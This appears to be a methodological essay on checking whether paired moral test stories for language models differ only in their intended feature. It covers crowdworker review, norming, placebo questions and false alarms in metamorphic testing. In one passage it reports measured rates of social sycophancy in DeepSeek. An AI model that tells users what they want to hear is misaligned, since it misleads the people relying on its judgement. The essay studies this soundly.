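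If the faithful set is the other 48% of the posts, the 13-point drop implies that the measured rate was about 25 points higher on the unfaithful retellings than on the faithful ones (13 / 0.52). Some of that gap may come from the conflicts themselves, since complicated stories are probably harder both to retell and to judge. Wang's project is small, and deciding which details are important is a matter of judgement, but an error rate around one half is much too high to leave unchecked in a benchmark.

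Other researchers inherit these errors when they reuse the pairs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) sampled 1,000 pairs to compare chatbots' public websites with the interfaces that developers use. Two annotators checked the automatic scoring of open-ended answers without knowing which model had written each answer. The paper counts a pair as valid if the model gave a usable verdict on both posts, so its figure of 99.92% valid pairs doesn't measure whether the posts matched.

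Faulty pairs distort a comparison less than they distort an absolute figure. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43% of pairs on its website and 82.3% through the developer interface. Both conditions used the same posts, so faulty retellings alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the 82.3% could considerably overstate how often DeepSeek is sycophantic.

### Manual review in MoralChoice

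Scherrer and colleagues read the scenarios that models generated for MoralChoice, their 2023 survey of models' moral beliefs. Each scenario offers two possible actions. These aren't pairs in the sense used here, but the review is a useful precedent.

The researchers started with 1,142 easy scenarios, in which one action should be clearly better. They removed duplicates and checked that the scenarios were coherent. Three annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the majority decided. This left 687, a discard rate of 40%. The researchers also wrote 100 difficult scenarios by hand and used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to expand them to 2,000. They removed duplicates and incoherent examples themselves and kept 680, a discard rate of 66%. Neither rate is a good guide to what a reviewer would reject today, because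 current models write far better scenarios and the totals don't separate duplicates from real faults.

A majority vote of three annotators is also a noisy filter for borderline cases. If 60% of all annotators would call a scenario clear, a random panel of three will keep it 65% of the time. If 90% would call it clear, the panel will keep it 97% of the time. So a scenario that splits annotators almost evenly may be kept or dropped depending on which three review it.

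Scherrer and colleagues' additional labels are more useful for checking pairs. They designed the scenarios around ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", but a scenario meant to break one rule could break several. For example, throwing a grenade breaks the rules against killing, causing pain and disabling people. They therefore had three annotators mark every rule that each action broke.

Annotators could do the same for both texts of a moral pair, using a list of features, like the one suggested for judge models, instead of a list of rules.

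### Designing a task for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can do much of this work, because comparing two short stories takes patience more than training in ethics. The form they fill in matters a great deal. Rao and colleagues' form didn't ask about other changes, and Chen and colleagues' workers never saw the originals, so neither group could report off-target changes. A task that is meant to find off-target changes could work like this:

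1. The worker studies some solved examples. For the ladder story, these would include Rewrites A and B. They should also include a harmless change and a deletion that matters, such as lost remorse.
2. The worker sees the two texts side by side, in random order, with no mention of the target feature or of any model's verdict.
3. The worker lists every difference in fact, motive, relationship or tone.
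4. Only then does the worker rate each difference on whether it could change somebody's moral judgement.
5. The researcher compares the lists with the target feature and rejects or repairs pairs with anything else of importance on them.

The Reddit audit doesn't show whether the reviewers saw the same changes and disagreed about their importance, or whether each missed changes that the other saw. Had the reviewers listed the differences before rating them, this would be mostly clear. The two problems need different remedies. Clearer rules and a pilot discussion, like the one Cheng and colleagues held, can help with disagreements about importance, while more readers can help with oversights.

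Software can highlight the words that differ between versions, which makes small edits almost impossible to miss. This doesn't help with a post retold from another point of view, because most of the text would be highlighted. For those rewrites, workers could instead label the features of each text separately.

### How many raters, and whose answer counts

A majority vote suits questions of judgement, such as whether an action is clearly preferable, but it is a bad rule for detecting changes, because the one rater who spots a change may be right and the two who missed it wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs are invalid, and that each rater independently catches half of the invalid pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones.

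| Rule | Invalid pairs left | Valid pairs left | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| Three raters, reject if two flag the pair | 100 | 778 | 11% |
| Three raters, reject if anyone flags it | 25 | 583 | 4% |
| Three raters, an expert correctly settles every flag | 25 | 800 | 3% |

A majority vote of three raters catches no more invalid pairs than a single rater does. Discarding every pair that any of the three flags catches far more, but also discards over a quarter of the valid pairs. The best result comes from having an expert review only the pairs that crowdworkers flag, about 390 in this example. Real raters will do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because they tend to overlook the same subtle changes.

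The expert should see the listed differences but not who listed them or how many people did. When the dispute is about how important a difference is and a reasonable person could take either side, the safest course is to drop the pair or mark it as contested. If the researcher settles all of these cases privately, the finished set will reflect one person's view of what matters morally.

Measuring agreement between raters also requires a reasonably large sample. Cheng and colleagues calculated that with three raters they needed at least 113 examples to show that a kappa of 0.6 was above 0.5, and they used 150 for each trait. The Reddit audit had two reviewers and 100 rewrites. When faults are rare, it also helps to report how many flags the raters shared, because kappa alone gives little information.

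Researchers can test workers with a mix of planted errors and clean pairs, just as they can test judge models, but ten planted errors aren't enough to assess one person. A worker who catches five of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Testing twenty workers on ten errors each gives the group's detection rate to within roughly seven points.

### Pay and chatbots

If a worker needs four minutes to read two 300-word stories and list the differences, each pair costs $1 at the $15 an hour that Rao and colleagues aimed for. Having three workers check each of 1,000 pairs would cost $3,000 before the platform's fees, and checking all of the Reddit rewrites this way would cost nearly $100,000. Pairs as short as the ladder story might take a minute each, which would reduce the cost of 1,000 pairs to $750.

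Chen and colleagues paid three cents per sentence pair. At $15 an hour, that covers about seven seconds of work, which may be enough to label two sentences but not to compare two stories. Low pay per item rewards workers for skimming, and a pair nearly always looks fine to someone who skims it.

It also rewards people who paste the texts into a chatbot. Kilov and colleagues' warning about machine-written answers in online survey panels applies here, and a form that asks for a written list of differences makes using a chatbot especially tempting. The researcher would then be paying human wages for a judge model, probably one that makes the same mistakes as the judge used earlier in the pipeline. The researcher couldn't detect this from high agreement, because three workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

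Planted errors are of limited use for detecting workers who rely on a language model, since a good model can catch them too. The most useful are errors that judge models missed in a trial run but human readers caught, because a worker who keeps missing those in particular is probably relying on a model. Blocking copy and paste slows cheating, though a worker can still photograph the screen. For a small set of pairs, it may be simpler to pay a few known reviewers properly and watch them review the first dozen.

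## Participant ratings that reveal hidden differences

A reviewer comparing two stories side by side looks mainly for differences in the text. But the stories can also differ in how bad the harm seems, or in what readers assume about facts the text leaves out. To find these differences, researchers can ask participants to read the stories and rate properties such as the severity of the harm. Doing this before using the stories in a test is called norming.

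The best example comes from OffTheRails, the set of dilemmas that includes the story of Noor's park. A 2023 version had problems with severity, and another version followed in 2024 after norming. GPT-4 wrote both versions, and the researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 on them. Those models are now obsolete, but people's reactions to the stories are still informative.

### Eight versions of a dilemma

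For *Off The Rails* (2023), Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a template that varies three features of a dilemma. In one item, an urban planner called Jake must decide whether to demolish a historic building to make way for a hospital. The building will survive unless he orders its demolition, and he does. The right-hand column shows what the template would change.

| Feature | Jake's story | Alternative |
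|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | Means: the hospital requires the demolition | Side effect: the benefit doesn't depend on the harm |
| Evitability | Evitable: the building survives if Jake does nothing | Inevitable: another planner would order the demolition anyway |
| Agency | Act: Jake orders the demolition | Omission: Jake could prevent the demolition but doesn't |

Two options for each feature make eight versions of each of the 50 scenarios.

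Some of these versions are much more alike than others. Changing evitability or agency does not change the harm. But to vary the role of the harm, the prompt required GPT-4 to write two independent situations, so the means story and the side-effect story could involve entirely different harms and benefits.

### What the structural check missed

Two of the researchers reviewed all 50 scenarios. One judged that 88% followed the assigned structure, the other 92%, and they agreed 91.84% of the time. These figures imply that the first reviewer faulted six scenarios and the second four, with three in common. That would give a kappa of about 0.56, far higher than the kappa for unintended changes in the Reddit rewrites.

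The researchers then recruited 100 participants online and showed them stories from ten of the scenarios. Each person rated 16 stories from 1 to 5 on whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. Earlier research suggested that people would be harsher when the harm was a means, when it was avoidable and when the agent acted. But none of the three features changed the average permissibility rating by more than 0.11 points, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect for any of them.

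The severity of the harm had a much stronger effect. Five members of the laboratory rated how much harm and how much good each of the ten scenarios involved. Participants gave more harmful stories lower permissibility ratings (estimated effect −0.57, 95% interval −0.67 to −0.46). The amount of good had no measurable effect.

In another item, a military strategist called Sarah orders the killing of a child to gain approval for a mission that could save countless lives. The harm is necessary for the benefit, as in Jake's story, so the reviewers were right to pass both stories on structure. Their other question, whether the story tested the desired behaviour, didn't mention severity either. The prompt even called for a harm completely different from those in its examples.

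The means stories and the side-effect stories also differed systematically in severity. On a five-point scale, the lab members rated the harm at an average of 4.10 in the means stories and 2.80 in the side-effect stories. The expected benefit was also greater in the means stories, at 4.40 against 3.10. Anyone comparing the two sets was therefore also comparing larger harms and benefits with smaller ones.

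Differences in severity between the stories can make a tested model look more sensitive to the target feature than it is. GPT-4 attributed more intention to agents in the means stories, by 0.85 points. When the researchers accounted for harm and good, the difference fell to 0.65. The estimates are imprecise, so the drop could be due to chance, but it would be expected if GPT-4 was responding partly to severity.

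Fränken and colleagues attributed their failure to reproduce earlier findings on permissibility to variation in harm and good. That explanation is incomplete, because the means stories were more harmful, which should have made them seem less permissible and exaggerated the predicted effect. More likely, severe harms outweighed everything else in readers' judgments. Readers who object to killing a child may give the lowest rating whether or not the death was a means to an end.

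At least one printed item also has a structural problem. Quentin, a kindergarten teacher, introduces a programme that tires the children and then doesn't prevent it from going ahead. Under the template, this counts as an omission, although Quentin started the programme.

### Norming the 2024 version

For the second version, Fränken and colleagues split the generation into two steps. They also used examples in the prompt to ask for two levels of intensity, pairing mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with very good outcomes.

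The researchers recruited 80 participants to check whether GPT-4 had followed these instructions. Each participant saw 40 items. Each item had a background sentence and a sentence describing a harm or a benefit, and participants rated how good or bad the event was on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the scale in a second version of the survey to balance out any preference for one end.

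Participants rated the severe harms 1.42 points worse than the mild ones (95% interval 1.32 to 1.53) and the very good outcomes 0.69 points better than the mild benefits (0.59 to 0.81). GPT-4 had produced two levels of each, though it separated the harms more clearly than the benefits. The ratings showed no credible difference between means stories and side-effect stories, so the 2023 imbalance had apparently disappeared.

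The researchers kept only the mild items and asked another 100 people about permissibility and intention. In the table, a positive number means the difference went in the predicted direction, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Comparison | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect more permissible than means | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) |
| Inevitable harm more permissible than evitable | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.22) | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) |
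| Omission more permissible than act | 0.00 (−0.12 to 0.10) | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) |
| More intention for means than side effect | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.43) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| More intention for evitable harm than inevitable | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |

The 2024 results look more like the earlier research, but the improvement is uneven. The estimated effect of means on permissibility is 0.09 in both versions, with a narrower interval in 2024. The effect of evitability on permissibility roughly doubled. Because the prompts and stories changed along with the norming, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the norming.

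The result for acts and omissions went the wrong way. Participants found it slightly more permissible to cause the harm than to fail to prevent it. The paper describes this as no credible effect, but the interval excludes zero, which was the researchers' own criterion for the other two features. (For intention, acting and failing to act made no clear difference.)

Norming could not have revealed the cause of this, because participants rated only the harm and the benefit and never saw the sentences that made the harm inevitable or turned the act into an omission. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may judge failing to stop another person, as in the omission stories, differently from failing to stop a natural process. A reader might think that Noor has no right to block a colleague's park renovation, or might think the opposite, and either view would affect the comparison.

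Only ten of the 50 scenarios went through norming and the main experiment. The other 40 account for 320 of the 400 items, and their severity has not been measured. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The 80 participants supplied about 3,200 ratings. If each rating took ten seconds, that would be about nine hours of work, or $135 at $15 an hour before platform fees. Covering all 50 scenarios the same way would cost less than $700.

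### What readers fill in

Fränken and colleagues noticed another possible reason for their weak effects. In the evitable version of the park story, the disruption would happen only if Noor renovated the park. But readers might assume that somebody else would renovate it if Noor didn't, which would make the harm seem inevitable even though the text has the right structure.

Survey researchers have a name for the condition that fails here. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if changing one detail leaves readers' beliefs about the background facts alone. If *Z* is the version that reader *i* sees and *B* is what the reader believes about some background fact, the condition is

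*B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every reader

Even when two versions of a case differ in only one stated feature, readers may assume they differ in others. Features go together in the real world, so a sensible reader who learns about one will make guesses about the others.

The main experiment used a story about a country that is about to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers told some of their 3,080 American respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether they would support attacking it. They also asked about ten background facts, such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the story, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. Those told it was a democracy pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country that was friendlier to the United States. Any difference in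 support for an attack might therefore have come from those assumptions.

The imbalance made little difference to the conclusion in this case. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the experiment, including one that largely removed the imbalance. So a failure of information equivalence makes a result doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong. The problem is easy to overlook. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of it in only 14% of them.

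### Placebo questions for the ladder story

Questions about facts that should not have changed work like a placebo in a medical trial, where any apparent effect is a warning sign. According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo question asks about something that readers might plausibly infer from the changed detail and that could affect their final judgement, but that the detail would not change in reality. When the changed detail was whether a country was a democracy, they asked about the country's wealth ten years earlier rather than its current wealth, because democracy can make a country richer.

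For the ladder story, different participants would read the base case, Rewrite A and Rewrite B, so that nobody could compare the texts. These are invented results:

| Question | Base case | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the neighbour agree to the loan? (share answering yes) | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| How much did the neighbour need the ladder that day? (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| How old is the neighbour? (average guess) | 51 | 50 | 77 |
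| How well do Dana and the neighbour know each other? (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first question checks that the rewrite changed readers' perception of the target feature, which matters because readers learn only that Dana asked. The next two questions reveal the flaw in Rewrite B, although anyone who compared the texts would also have caught it.

The result for Rewrite A is more useful. Rewrite A differs from the base case by one word, and comparing the texts would not show any change in the neighbour's need. But a neighbour who agrees to lend a ladder can probably spare it, so readers may assume the neighbour needs it less when Dana asks. If they do, a change in their verdict could be due to consent, need or both.

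The neighbour's annoyance that evening would make a poor placebo question. Taking a ladder without asking annoys people, so a difference in those ratings would be part of the effect of consent. The question about need should refer to the time before Dana turned up, for the same reason that the questions in the democracy study were about the past.

Once a placebo question reveals a problem, the researcher can try to repair the story. Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies, which could be applied to the ladder story as follows.

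| Remedy | Result in the democracy study | Equivalent for the ladder story |
|---|---|---|
| Ask readers to treat the case as abstract | No real improvement | "This is a general case, not about real neighbours" |
| State the background facts | Helped with the stated facts and closely related ones | Both versions say that the neighbour had no use for the ladder that day |
| Let chance decide the feature | Reduced the imbalance most | Dana phones to ask, and the call either gets through or fails because of a network fault |

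Stating the facts is the easiest repair, but a story that rules out every inference soon becomes long and strange. The phone call has a different drawback, because in the version where it fails, Dana has still tried to ask, which is more considerate than not trying. The repaired pair tests a narrower question about consent than the original pair did.

Using chance to explain the difference between two versions works better when the target feature is an outcome. In an experiment on conflict between China and the United States, American respondents read either that China had shot down a US plane or only that the two countries were in a dispute. Those who read about the shooting inferred more hostile intent. In a revised version, a Chinese plane made dangerous passes and then either hit the American plane or narrowly missed it. Beliefs about hostile intent were then about the same in both groups.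 A pair of moral test cases about outcomes could do the same, with one careless act that either injures somebody or narrowly misses them.

Placebo questions need far more readers than an audit does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, a study needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

readers for each version. That is 64 for half a standard deviation and about 180 for 0.3. At a minute per reader and $15 an hour, 128 readers cost $32, which is affordable for one pair but not for thousands. A researcher could use placebo questions on a sample from each kind of rewrite and repair the instructions for any kind that fails. A result of "no significant difference" from a small sample says little, so it is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would be tolerable and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

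Some differences will remain however the cases are revised, because features such as intention and perceived severity do not vary independently. Researchers can at least use participant ratings to measure how large those differences are.

### What models fill in

The finished test is given to language models, which might not make the same assumptions as people. The available evidence suggests that models readily fill in unstated facts, but it comes from models simulating shoppers, survey respondents and chatbot users, not from models judging moral stories.

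In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to imagine shopping for 40 grocery products, varied each price from zero to twice the normal level, and had the model fill in other details of the scene. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper paid last time, the price of a rival product and the number of days until the product expired. None of these should depend on a price that the experimenter sets.

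Human participants bought less as prices rose, but the model's simulated purchases were most frequent at middling prices. This may be partly because the model responds to a low price as if the product were old.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They gave each simulated user an age and a sex. In one experiment, the user then talked to a chatbot that was either positive or negative about a book or film. Afterwards the researchers asked about traits that a conversation can't change, such as race, citizenship and political party, and compared the answers using

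distance = ½ Σ |*P*(answer | first condition) − *P*(answer | second condition)|

A distance of 0 means the answers had the same distribution in both conditions, and 1 means the distributions did not overlap. Chance alone pushes the measured distance above 0, but the researchers still found substantial distances across models and datasets, which varied widely. With films, the two models they expected to be worst at inferring context showed very little change. Better models may therefore infer more from a small edit, which would worsen this problem for moral pairs as models improve.

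Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, call such an edit a "composite intervention" because telling a model that somebody is 65 may also imply retirement, poor health and a lower income. They argue this but don't test it directly.

A researcher can also put placebo questions to the tested model, in a separate conversation for each version of the story. This costs almost nothing. Suppose a model judges the base case wrong and Rewrite A acceptable, and also rates the neighbour's need for the ladder as greater in the base case. The researcher can add to both versions that the neighbour had no use for the ladder that day. If the verdicts no longer differ, the model was probably responding to the difference in need, which is reasonable. A model's answer to a placebo question may not match what influenced its verdict, so rerunning the pair with the added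 detail gives better evidence.

Added details can also cause problems. Gui and Toubia note that mentioning a rival product makes the model give it more weight than an ordinary shopper would. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, general facts such as region and income sometimes increased the drift, while facts closely related to the topic usually reduced it. These findings favour adding a sentence about the neighbour's need to the ladder story rather than a paragraph of biography.

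Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model how the experiment works, which improved the simulations for every model they tested. This suits moral pairs badly, because telling a model that the researcher is varying only consent also reveals which detail the test is about.

### Using material that people have already rated

Researchers can avoid some of this work by choosing texts that already have ratings. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used such texts to build what are in effect invariance pairs in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed a short description of an unrelated experience before a moral question and measured whether the answer changed.

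The descriptions came from a database of short first-person stories that people had rated from 1 to 9 for pleasantness. The researchers removed stories about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these events might excuse somebody from their usual duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson or a change of mood. They then took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from the rest and rewrote them by hand in the second person. They chose 30 images from another rated collection in a similar way. The word "Later" separated each story from the moral question.

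Some questions came from Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice, and others from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday situations for the model to judge. The table gives average probabilities.

| Model and answer | No added story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B chooses the clearly better action | 96% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 chooses the clearly better action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
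| Gemma 3 4B calls the behaviour wrong | 51% | 34% | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 calls the behaviour wrong | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

Adding a story about an unpleasant experience lowered Llama's score by 30 points, but adding a neutral story lowered it by 21, so most of the drop came from adding a story at all. Without the neutral stories, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the unpleasant experience. The researchers could justify their choice of neutral stories because they based it on existing ratings.

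However, the ratings can't show that a story is morally irrelevant. In the printed unpleasant example, a drunk man at a railway station grabs your sleeve and won't let go. In the printed neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The stories differ in pleasantness, but also in whether anyone else is present and whether you might be in danger. If the next question is about helping a stranger, someone who has just had a fright might reasonably be more cautious.

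Qwen3 4B appears to have reasoned along these lines. When the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it used the earlier experience to guess that the user might be in a bad mood, and then used that guess to predict what the user was likely to do. The added story had changed the model's assumptions about the person making the choice. A placebo question about that person's mood or sense of safety would test for this directly.

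The Norm Bank results are harder to explain away, because the experience happened to the judge while someone else did the behaviour being judged. A nasty encounter at a station should not affect the verdict, yet the unpleasant stories made GPT-4.1 much more likely to call the behaviour wrong. Most of the tested models are small, and GPT-4.1 is now old, so such stories may sway current models less.

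Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance depends on context and that they couldn't validate it for every purpose. The original ratings also cover only the first-person version of each story, presented by itself. Nobody rated the second-person versions or the specific pairings of story and dilemma that the models read.

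## Errors found after the tests were run

The checks described so far all take place before testing. Researchers can also run the test first, then take a sample of the apparent failures and check how many are real model errors. The largest review of this kind covers general language tasks rather than moral ones.

### A review of 967 apparent failures

In software engineering, metamorphic testing compares a program's answers to related inputs. For example, paraphrasing a question should leave the answer unchanged, while adding "not" to a statement should usually change it. Each such rule is called a metamorphic relation, and a pair of answers that breaks it is a violation. Invariance pairs correspond to rules under which the answer should stay the same, and change pairs to rules under which it should differ.

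Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to four tasks. They used ordinary code for the simpler edits, such as typing errors, and an open model, Hermes 2, for the harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 itself, and 18% ended in a violation. All three models are old, and a current model would probably write fewer faulty paraphrases.

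The researchers then reviewed a sample of the violations by hand, using a web page that highlighted the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs. About 38% of the sampled violations were false alarms, and the rest were real faults. This false-alarm rate is within the range of 0% to 57% reported in earlier studies, mostly of translation and question-answering software.

The published accounts give different sample sizes. The paper's introduction gives 937, as do *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software, and *From Untestable to Testable*, a magazine column by Terragni. The results section gives 967 twice, and this is almost certainly correct. The researchers drew three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so with three models and 108 pairings of task and relation, a full sample would have been 972. Two of the relations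 produced almost no violations, which easily explains a shortfall of 5 but not of 35.

The 62% is an average in which each combination counts equally, so a relation that the models violated 80% of the time counted no more than one they violated 2% of the time. It would therefore be unsafe to multiply 18% by 62% and conclude that the true failure rate is 11%. The three researchers also divided the violations among themselves and report no measure of agreement, so another team might have judged some of them differently.

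### Where the false alarms came from

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The rewrite changed too much or too little | A question about the capital of Chile asks for its "apitpul" |
| The software misjudged whether two answers matched | It treats two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers |
| More than one answer was correct | Charles II was both the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I |
| The relation made no sense for that text | One case in the whole sample |
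| Other | The model returned nothing |

Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of these errors. It includes edits that changed the meaning when the answer was supposed to stay the same, and edits that were too slight when the answer was supposed to change.

The other causes depended heavily on the task. One task used the three entailment labels, which software can compare exactly, so it had no false alarms from mismatched answers. Rating the sentiment of film reviews produced few such false alarms, because the answers were numbers. It was much harder to score answers to questions about a passage, or names for the relation between two people or things, because the model replied in its own words. Different phrasings of "unknown" caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering, and multiple correct answers caused 24% of those in naming relations. Cho and colleagues' paper on the software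 reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70% for particular relations and tasks.

Most moral tests resemble the three-label task because the model picks one of a few fixed verdicts. This format should remove most scoring errors, leaving faulty rewrites as the main source of false alarms.

Whether a rewrite is faulty can also depend on the question. Cho and colleagues point out that "tallest building" and "highest building" are interchangeable in a request for information, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make it more positive. Similarly, changing Dana's neighbour from a friend to a stranger might not matter when judging whether Dana broke a promise, but it could matter when judging whether Dana was rude.

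The review covered only violations, so it can't show how often a faulty rewrite produced a pass. A pass is also weak evidence that the answers are right. In about 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the test still passed, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs.

### How invalid pairs distort a reported rate

Suppose that a share *e* of the pairs in a finished test is invalid. (This is the remaining error.) Let *v* be the violation rate on valid pairs and *u* the rate on invalid ones. The rate that the researcher observes is

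*r* = (1 − *e*)*v* + *eu*

and solving for the rate on valid pairs gives

*v* = (*r* − *eu*) / (1 − *e*)

On invariance pairs, a violation is a flip. If a model flips on 10% of the pairs, 8% of the pairs are invalid and the model flips on half of those, then

*v* = (0.10 − 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.92 = 0.065

If a set of 1,000 pairs has 60 flips among its 920 valid pairs and 40 among its 80 invalid ones, then 40% of the apparent violations are artefacts, even though 92% of the pairs are valid.

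The size of the distortion is

*r* − *v* = *e*(*u* − *v*)

A few bad pairs distort the observed failure rate most when the model rarely fails on good ones. If the observed rate had been 50% instead of 10%, the same 80 bad pairs would not have changed it, because the model would have flipped equally often on good and bad pairs. As models become more consistent, a fixed number of bad pairs therefore accounts for a larger share of their apparent failures.

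This calculation depends on *u*, which researchers seldom know. If the model flipped on 20% of the invalid pairs, *v* would be 0.091 and artefacts would make up 16% of the violations. If it flipped on 80%, *v* would be 0.039 and artefacts would make up 64%.

A manual review of the violations avoids this problem. If reviewers find that a share *a* of them comes from invalid pairs, then

*v* = *r*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *e*)

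which doesn't contain *u*. It also depends very little on *e* when *e* is small. With *r* at 0.10 and *a* at 0.4, *v* is 0.060 if *e* is close to zero and 0.067 if *e* is 10%.

### Repeating the test doesn't help

Running a test several times helps remove random noise, but it doesn't remove faulty rewrites, because the model receives the same faulty text every time. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same inputs, and 28% failed all ten times.

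The researchers broke these results down by their manual labels. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewriting, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. False alarms caused by mismatched answers mostly went away on repetition, with 0% to 11% failing every time, depending on the type.

A researcher who reports only the failures that always recur could therefore end up with a larger share of artefacts. In the example above, 40 of the 100 violations were artefacts. If artefacts and real faults recurred at the rates Cho and colleagues found, about 18 artefacts and 13 real faults would recur in all ten runs, and the share of artefacts would rise from 40% to 59%. Generating a new rewrite each time, as CHIVE's reproducibility filter does, is a better test.

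### Change pairs can err in either direction

When the verdicts on a change pair ought to differ, a model commits a violation if it gives the same verdict on both cases. Invalid pairs can then make a model look better than it is. In the ladder example, the model whose verdicts depend on the neighbour's need but not on consent changes its verdict on Rewrite B, and the researcher wrongly counts this as a correct response to consent.

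Suppose a model fails on 40% of valid change pairs, and 10% of the pairs are invalid. If the off-target changes nearly always cause a flip, the model might fail on 10% of the invalid pairs, and the observed failure rate would be 37%. If the off-target changes usually cancel the flip, or the rewrite never changed the target feature, the model might fail on 90% of the invalid pairs, and the observed rate would be 45%. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same set and partly cancel out, so a plausible overall rate is not evidence that the pairs are valid.

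Reviewers need to read a sample of the pairs on which the verdict flipped, as well as the failures, because some passes are undeserved.

### Flip rates in the Reddit study

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give flip rates for three families of rewrites: surface edits (removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail), changes of viewpoint, and persuasive sentences.

They compare these rates with a "noise floor", the share of dilemmas where three runs of the same model on the original post did not all give the same answer. The table's last column is a new estimate, explained below.

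| Model | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion | Noise floor | Flips expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1–3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2–4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3–7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4–9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 3–6% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changes of viewpoint have a real effect, while surface edits are mostly indistinguishable from noise because their flip rate of 7.5% falls within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. But that noise floor is too high for this comparison. It counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas a flip is counted only when one run on the rewrite differs from the majority of three runs on the original.

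If a model gives the less common of two verdicts with probability *p*, three runs disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). A fourth run differs from the majority about one-third as often as this when *p* is small, and two-thirds as often when *p* is one half. Noise alone should therefore produce flips at between one-third and two-thirds of the stated floor, or about 3% to 6% across the four models. DeepSeek's surface flips could still all be noise, but most of GPT-4.1's are not.

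The remaining surface flips could occur because models react to trivial details or because some of the edited details weren't trivial. If about 8% of the pairs were invalid and the models flipped on half of them, those flips and 4% noise would together explain the entire observed flip rate of 7.5%. The manual audit can't rule this out, because at least one reviewer flagged an unintended change in 26 of the 100 rewrites. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the broad conclusion that surface edits rarely change a verdict still holds, because unintended changes in these rewrites would mostly add flips.

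### Is viewpoint really the cause?

By the same arithmetic, about 44% of the viewpoint rewrites would have to be invalid to explain a flip rate of 24.3%. That share is high, but the audit provides little evidence against it. The audit pooled all eleven kinds of rewrite, and the paper doesn't give separate results for viewpoint rewrites. If the sample was spread evenly, it included only about 18 of them. Wang found that about half of the retold posts in ELEPHANT had lost important details, although those retellings also switched to a different narrator and so were harder to write.

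Changing the viewpoint can alter implied agency, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves caution. One of their printed extracts also contains a more ordinary error. The original narrator keeps a gaming chair that "my ex" had lent or given, but the third-person version refers to "their partner". Whether the couple are still together could affect who ought to have the chair.

The instructions to the tested models are a bigger problem. One passage of the paper describes identical instructions for every condition, but another describes prompts tailored to each format, and the printed prompts differ. For the original posts, the prompt names the forum and asks whether the poster is "the asshole". For the third-person versions, it asks whether the main person is "at fault" and words the answer options differently. Somebody can behave like an asshole without being at fault for the dispute, so some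 of the flipped verdicts may be reasonable responses to the change in question.

In the same study, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. These figures come from 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of each verdict. They would probably be lower for the full collection, where the most stable verdict is also the most common. Even so, a change of prompt could account for much of the 24.3%. Testing the models on the original posts with the neutral prompt would separate the two effects.

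Other conclusions from the study vary in how much they depend on clean rewrites.

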